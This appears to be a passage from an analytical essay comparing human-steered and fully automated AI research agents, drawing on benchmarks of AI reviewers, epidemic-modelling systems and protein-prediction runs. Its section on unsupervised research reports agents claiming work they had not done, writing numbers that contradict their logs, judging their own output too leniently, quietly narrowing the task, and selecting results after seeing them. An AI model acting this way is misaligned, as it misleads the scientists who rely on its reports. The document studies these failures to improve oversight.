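*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a GPT-5 system that checked published AI papers for mistakes with a definite right answer. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2% of them. At 9.5 minutes per reported mistake, a reviewer would spend about 11 minutes for each real error found. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark, the best precision any model achieved on real errors was 6.1%. At that precision and the same checking speed, a reviewer would spend about two and a half hours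 per real error.

Automated review has worked better in mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five reports were correct. With so few reports, the true precision could still be as low as 48%. But mathematicians can usually settle whether a step in a proof is valid, while astronomers may reasonably disagree about whether a simulation matches observations well enough.

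False alarms also add up when a paper has to pass many checks. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe it, GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 agent-written papers four times against a list of criteria, and a paper failed on research integrity if it missed any one criterion. Only 21 passed. Many of the failures were probably deserved, but if such a list had 20 criteria and the AI wrongly failed a sound paper on each one 2% of the time, about a third of sound papers would fail (1 − 0.98²⁰).

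### Which tasks to give to machines

The high and low detection rates mostly come from different tasks. A planted error has a definite answer and often leaves a clue, such as two numbers that disagree. AI reviewers find these errors well when they have the evidence and use it. A missing control or an unnecessary rule may leave no contradiction, and to notice it, a reviewer has to know what the work is for and what a good version would contain.

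The difference in results depends on whether the reviewer has something to compare the work with, such as a record, a specification, a calculation or a well-known rule. Whether the errors were planted or real doesn't fully explain it, because every system missed deletions that Litvak planted, while Castillo-Ramirez's AI found real mistakes.

| Review task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Compare reported numbers with saved results | AI with the full record |
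| Compare code with a complete specification | AI that can run the code, plus fixed tests |
| Look for known kinds of mistakes in a finished paper | AI first, then a person to confirm serious reports |
| Apply a field's unwritten conventions | A person, who should write them into the specification |
| Notice missing data, controls or assumptions | A person, with AI suggestions |
| Decide whether a rule or an assumption belongs in the model | A person |
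| Decide whether a known flaw changes the decision | A person, with advice from the strongest models |

An AI reviewer with the code and the specification should catch the wrong infectious period in the epidemic model. If the specification itself were wrong, an AI might question the value after checking it against published estimates for the virus, if there were any. For a new virus, the health department would need an epidemiologist who had seen the first patients' data.

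The boundary between these tasks has moved quickly. In the 2025 benchmark of real errors, no model detected more than 21.1% of them. About a year later, a model reached 99% on CRED for the first time. These are different tests, so the two percentages don't measure the change exactly, but the CRED results alone show how fast detection improved. Researchers have also begun to check their work with AI before anyone else sees it. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that AI found a major error in 5.95% of 656 mathematics papers posted before August 2026 and in 1.46% of 137 posted in August and September. The second figure is only two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop could be because mathematicians now correct AI-detected errors before posting, as many have privately said they do.

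Nobody has tracked judgments about missing or unwarranted content for as long. The low scores on instruction files come from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which now have successors. The SIRIS results suggest that some kinds of judgment can also improve quickly from one language model to the next. A team that wants to hand over more of its review should therefore test its AI reviewer on past scientific models with known faults, including some with an assumption or a control deleted. It should repeat the test whenever the language model or the prompt changes.

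## Interactive correction compared with full automation

If AI reviewers take over much of the search for errors, scientists still have to decide how to use the time saved. In interactive correction, a scientist redirects or repairs the model while the agent is building it. In full automation, the scientist sets the task and sees only the finished result. The choice between them depends largely on whether the scientist can contribute something that the agent couldn't have had from the start.

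### What a person can add

Sometimes a person contributes by supplying missing information. In the vaccination study by Gozzi and colleagues, the prompt asked for a "high" vaccination rate but gave no number. In three of the four runs, the AI chose rates between 1% and 1.3% a day, and hospital occupancy under rapid vaccination peaked at no more than about 3,200 beds. In the fourth, it chose 0.5% a day, and occupancy peaked at 45,161. Occupancy stayed below the limit of 55,000 beds in every run, so the conclusion was the same. With a limit of 40,000, the fourth run would have ruled out a strategy that the other three supported. Getting the rate from a health official would have prevented that disagreement.

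A person can also choose a better direction for the research. An astronomer used DiscoveryAgent, Queen and colleagues' research system, to find nearby galaxies from images and brightness measurements. The agents could either sort galaxies into near and far or estimate each one's distance, and a model that improved at one task didn't necessarily improve at the other. The astronomer repeatedly had to decide which task mattered more, because that depended on the model's purpose.

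People can also correct the agents between rounds, as an economist did in a project with the same system when the agents kept trying to infer causes from survey data that the economist only wanted to describe. A person can also reject a result, as HLER's investigator did with the paper on China's rural health scheme.

An automatic run can get some of these things in other ways. The scientist can put information and priorities in the original request, tests can prompt the agent to repair its code, and a fixed rule can stop a run that fails a statistical check. These methods work when someone knows beforehand what the agent will need. But in the astronomy project, nobody could have known at the start that a simple model using only five brightness measurements would beat the early models that also used images. The astronomer and the agents investigated this result for several rounds before they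 built a model that combined both sources successfully.

### Steering between rounds

DiscoveryAgent divides a project into rounds, and each round after the initial exploration tests one hypothesis. In the steered mode, a round has five steps:

1. An agent reads the findings so far and proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan for testing it.
2. The scientist reads the latest report and can question an audit agent about the code and logs.
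3. The scientist accepts a hypothesis, edits it, asks for a new version or writes a different one. They can also add general instructions, such as a rule against causal language.
4. A director agent tests the hypothesis by sending requests to other agents, which write code or search the literature. It doesn't ask for approval.
5. The system adds the results to its record of findings, saves the code and waits for the scientist.

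In the automatic mode, the first agent proposes a single hypothesis and the director tests it immediately.

The steered mode requires few decisions from the scientist. In a protein project, the scientist intervened in ten rounds, while the director could send up to 130 requests. Queen and colleagues report that this arrangement reduced approval fatigue, the weariness of confirming every small step.

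But the scientist can miss an error within a round. In a genetics project, the agents had to identify paralogs, genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. They grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene whose name began with "CD" ended up in one family, related or not. This error undermined the round's conclusion and was found only in a later audit. Before choosing the next hypothesis, the scientist could have asked the audit agent how the system had defined paralogs, but would have needed a reason to ask.

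### From prompt to paper

*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which five teams of agents, working in sequence, can turn a question about an epidemic into a finished paper without human help.

| Phase | What the agents do | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Search the literature, work out the mathematics and define the task | 158 seconds | $0.10 |
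| Modeling | Build the network of contacts, choose the disease model and set its parameters | 140 seconds | $0.72 |
| Simulation | Run the model many times and inspect the plots | 198 seconds | $0.23 |
| Analysis | Calculate results such as the peak number of infections | 177 seconds | $0.16 |
| Report writing | Draft, check and assemble the paper | 517 seconds | $0.36 |

Each team in EpidemIQs has a lead agent that plans the work, uses tools and reviews its own output. Software checks that the output contains every required field before the next team starts, but a completed field can still be wrong. EpidemIQs also has a copilot mode, in which the user must approve each phase or ask for more work. The modeling phase takes less than two and a half minutes, so a careful review of its assumptions would probably take longer.

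Samaei and colleagues ran the automatic mode 20 times on each of five questions. They counted a run as successful if human experts judged its conclusion correct and supported by its simulations.

| Question | Success rate |
|---|---|
| How do uneven numbers of contacts affect an epidemic? | about 90% |
| Why does transmission stop? | about 90% |
| What changes if contacts vary over time? | 65% |
| Can two competing viruses both survive? | 75% |
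| How many people must a vaccination program reach? | 80% |

The average across the five questions was 79%. The developers had used the first two while designing the system, and the average for the other three was 73%. These figures come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, so newer models might do better.

The vaccination question shows how hard it can be to judge success. Each infected person initially infects 4 others in a network where people have an average of 3 contacts. The vaccine completely prevents transmission. If vaccinators choose people at random, they need to reach 1 − 1/4 = 75% of the population. The harder part is working out what share they need to reach if they vaccinate only people with exactly 10 contacts.

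Early in the outbreak, someone with 10 contacts is 10/3 times as likely as the average person to catch the infection, and can then pass it to the 9 contacts who didn't infect them. If vaccinators reach a share f of the population, all with 10 contacts, the reproduction number becomes

4 − f × (10/3) × 9 = 4 − 30f

When f = 10%, this falls to 1 and the epidemic can no longer grow. Samaei and colleagues present 11.25% as a successful answer. That figure appears to come from a formula that uses 10 × 10 instead of 10 × 9 and includes the average squared number of contacts, here 15 (0.75 × 15/100 = 11.25%).

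The difference is small, and the mistake would lead planners to vaccinate slightly too many people. It would also be hard to detect by simulation, because both answers correctly predict that vaccinating well over 11.25% would stop the epidemic and vaccinating well under 10% would not. Only a simulation with a vaccination level between the two values could tell them apart. An expert in copilot mode could have checked the formula after the first phase, though the experts who judged the finished work seem to have accepted it.

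### Direct comparisons of the two modes

Queen and colleagues ran DiscoveryAgent in both modes on the protein task, which was to predict how replacing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, changes what a protein does. The data came from 217 sets of laboratory measurements, called assays. The agents learned from 555,501 variants, and the researchers tested the finished models on 140,810 others.

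The score was the Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted order of the variants with the measured order. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's predicted and measured rank. A perfect ranking scores 1. If a model ranks five variants correctly except for swapping two neighbors, then Σd² = 2 and the score is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

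| | Steered run | Automatic run |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation across assays | 0.551 | 0.531 |
| Rank among 113 methods | 2nd | 3rd |
| Final model | A new model trained on the measured effects, with 98 inputs | A weighted combination of existing predictors |
| Language model that wrote the code | Claude Opus 4.6 for most rounds, then Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The steered run did better on 134 of the 217 assays, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). But this test compares two finished models, with one scientist and one run in each mode, so it can't show that steering would help again. Another scientist might have chosen a worse direction, and a second automatic run might have found the better approach.

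The steered run also used a stronger language model for most of its rounds. Queen and colleagues tested both models, Opus and Sonnet, in a much simpler automatic system that gave a coding agent the task and repeatedly told it to continue. The median correlation was 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That 0.025 gap could be due to chance, but it is larger than the 0.020 gap between the steered and automatic runs. The researchers accept that they can't credit the improvement to steering alone.

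In December 2024, when the best available models were from the GPT-4 generation, Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony described a system called data-to-paper. It took a dataset through 17 steps to a finished paper, either automatically or with a person who could comment after the software checks and the AI review. On simple data and goals, about 80–90% of the automatic papers had no major errors. On more complex ones, the researchers found that human help became critical for accuracy. Later models can handle harder tasks, so the level of complexity at which human help becomes critical has probably risen since then.

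The HLER and AutoResearchClaw experiments also support some human involvement. But the AutoResearchClaw experiment used expert advice written before the runs began, so most of it could have been given to the system at the start.

The same may be true of the protein task. The scientist guided the agents toward modeling the effects of mutations directly, and one sentence in the original request might have had the same effect. A better experiment would compare automatic runs, automatic runs that begin with a scientist's written advice, and runs steered by a scientist. The difference between the last two groups would show the value of responding to results as they appear. The experiment would need several scientists and many runs in each group.

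### The case for full automation

The strongest argument for full automation is that a scientist's time is more expensive than an agent's work. Samaei and colleagues estimate that a study EpidemIQs completes in 20 minutes for $1.57 would take a person about 38 hours. If a scientist spent ten minutes reviewing each of the five phases, 100 studies would need about 83 hours of review. That review is worthwhile only if it improves the results more than spending the same time on something else, such as running more studies or writing better tests.

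Automatic runs can also produce excellent models. Working alone, DiscoveryAgent built a classifier for seven types of variable stars with a balanced accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a model that used measurements designed by experts. On the protein task, even the automatic run beat all but one of 106 published reference methods. Both tasks, unlike most in scientific modeling, had a clear score that the agents could use to compare their attempts.

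A well-designed system can replace some human guidance. Samaei and colleagues gave a single agent the same tools and instructions as EpidemIQs, but without the separate teams. Without human help, the single agent succeeded in 22% of runs with GPT-4.1, and the full system succeeded in 79%.

Automation also makes repeated runs affordable. Three runs of EpidemIQs cost less than $5. If each were right 79% of the time and their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be right in about 89% of cases (0.79³ + 3 × 0.79² × 0.21). In practice the gain would be smaller, because runs that use the same wrong formula will give the same wrong result.

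Software can also prevent some mistakes. The framework by Gozzi and colleagues keeps a list of every parameter with its units, type and permitted range. The agent writes the scenario in a short configuration file, and the framework's workflow checks that file against the list before running anything. If the agent gives a probability of 1.4 or invents a parameter, it gets an error message instead of a plausible epidemic curve.

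Gozzi and colleagues tested the framework in 50 sessions. An agent did each of five modeling tasks five times with the framework and five times by writing its own Python code with the same epidemic library. They measured time, cost, the number of turns and the amount of text the agent produced, but not whether the answers were correct. The framework cut the cost by 48% on a task that required fitting a model and then making a projection. It raised the cost by 81% on a comparison of 18 starting dates for a school closure, partly because it saved a complete record for each date. No scientist corrected the agent in either condition, so the experiment can't show that the checks make human review unnecessary. The researchers call for shared tests of correctness.

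The checks would also miss the wrong infectious period in the worked example, so a person would still need to review the model. The framework shortens that review and makes the error easier to find, because an epidemiologist could compare the short configuration file with the specification in a minute or two.

### Research without supervision

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Mellon study of unsupervised agents, reports much less encouraging results. The team asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to 15 papers and to list the conditions a good study would have to meet. Some proposals had a clear target, such as making a method faster. About half were more exploratory, such as finding the conditions under which a theory of plasma behavior breaks down, so the agents first had to decide which experiments would answer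 the question.

The nine agents worked without intervention from scientists. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, software restarted it and prompted it to assess its own work, up to a limit of five restarts.

None of the papers met every condition, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. The most common defects were claims of work the agent hadn't done, descriptions of methods that didn't match the code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. The agents' instructions stated the rules, such as the requirement that every number in the paper match an entry in the logs. The agents could still break these rules after reading them, whereas Epydemix rejects invalid settings.

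The results varied widely between agents.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 |
| The other six agents together | 0 of 90 |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its top score might partly reflect a bias toward its own way of working. Even so, the difference between 11 of 15 and none of 90 suggests that a better model can make unsupervised research much more reliable.

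Lee and colleagues found that agents often checked their own work too leniently, failed to go back when an approach wasn't working, and reduced the scope of the task without permission. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 58 of 64 self-assessments were too lenient. In an earlier study, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) found related problems in two other autonomous systems, which used test data during training, chose easier benchmarks, misused performance measures, and selected results after seeing them.

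A scientist who checked the work between rounds could have noticed that an agent had dropped half of the planned experiments. But Lee and colleagues did not test a group with human help, so the size of that benefit is unknown. An AI auditor might also have caught many of the defects without a scientist, since AI reviewers are good at comparing a paper with its logs. The agents needed an average of 14 hours per paper, while the automated grading took less than half an hour. A team could therefore schedule several automatic audits during each run and ask a scientist to look only when one of them finds a problem.

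### Steering toward a preferred answer

A scientist who sees results after every round can also steer the agents toward the answer the scientist expected. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposite beliefs drew different conclusions from the same data, and their analyses mostly passed review. One short paragraph stating a belief was enough to sway the agents, even though the instructions also asked for a rigorous analysis. The pattern held on all four questions in the study, including whether coffee affects health and whether social media harms teenagers' mental health.

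On immigration and support for the welfare state, the gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration could have no real effect.

Nobody steered these agents once they had started, so the experiment is direct evidence of bias in full automation but only indirect evidence about interactive correction. Still, the two sides diverged as they saw more results, and a scientist who chooses each new hypothesis after reading the last report has the same opportunity for bias many times in one project.

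The danger is smaller when models are judged on hidden data. In the protein project, the scientist's preferences could raise the final score only by producing a model that predicted better. The economics project had no such test. The economist and the agents first compared the cost of home insurance in six states, found the burden particularly heavy in Louisiana and Florida, and later narrowed the study to Florida. This is a normal way to explore data, and Queen and colleagues describe it openly. But a reader who saw only the Florida result might think the study had been about Florida from the beginning.

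Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that researchers could reasonably have chosen. Agents run a large number of plausible analyses and record them all. Then

m = number of analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one / number of analyses

If 30 out of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, m is 0.03. In the study of human teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5%, more than twice the share expected if the teams had picked analyses at random.

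This method uses full automation to check a choice that a person made. One of the agents' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 1,000 similar ones would cost roughly $1,700. When m is low, a reviewer should ask why the scientist chose that analysis. The result isn't necessarily wrong, because the scientist may have had a good reason to choose an unusual analysis. The method could miss a bias that affects every analysis, such as a mistake in the original data.

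### When the AI is the stronger partner

Even an unbiased person can make the result worse by overruling an agent that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

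People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.53. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). By the same calculation, the average score for people with AI would beat only about 36% of the scores of the better one alone.

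The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments. Leaving out the unusual experiments reduced the gap to −0.20 but didn't remove it. The results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, with human checks on small samples. Their 2024 analysis of mostly older kinds of AI had found the same pattern.

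When the AI is stronger than the person, a comparison with unaided people makes interactive correction look better than it is. People gained the most from AI in those cases, but they might have done even better by accepting its answer. To find out whether a scientist's corrections help, a team has to compare the corrected models with what the agent would have produced alone. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report the loss separately for cases where the AI is stronger, so the size of that risk is unclear.

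A simple calculation shows how corrections can do harm. Let a be the share of the agent's results that are right, r the share of wrong results that the person repairs, and s the share of right results that the person spoils. Then

share right after correction = a + (1 − a)r − as

and correction helps only if a is less than r/(r + s).

In the final experiment with the web agent Magentic-UI, people who used the original display rejected 54% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. Suppose they fix half of the wrong answers they reject, so r is 27%, and spoil every right answer they reject, so s is 8%.

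| Agent's results that are right | After correction |
|---|---|
| 60% | 66% |
| 77% | 77% |
| 95% | 89% |

The same person who helps a weak agent can harm a strong one, because the strong agent has fewer errors to fix and more correct results to spoil. If the person spoiled only 1% of correct results, correction would help until the agent was right about 96% of the time. A scientist working with a strong agent should therefore have good evidence before changing its work. They could run a test, ask an audit agent for the original record, or have the agent respond to the objection before anyone edits the code.

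The calculation assumes that both partners have the same information. If only the health department's epidemiologist has data on the first patients, even a very capable agent can't supply the right infectious period. The partners can also be better at different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They treat this as a pattern to test because the experiments also differed in other ways.

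For the epidemic model, the epidemiologist could provide the infectious period and decide which outcomes matter, and the agent could write and run the code. The epidemiologist would then compare the code's parameters with the specification and review the rest of the code only if a test failed.
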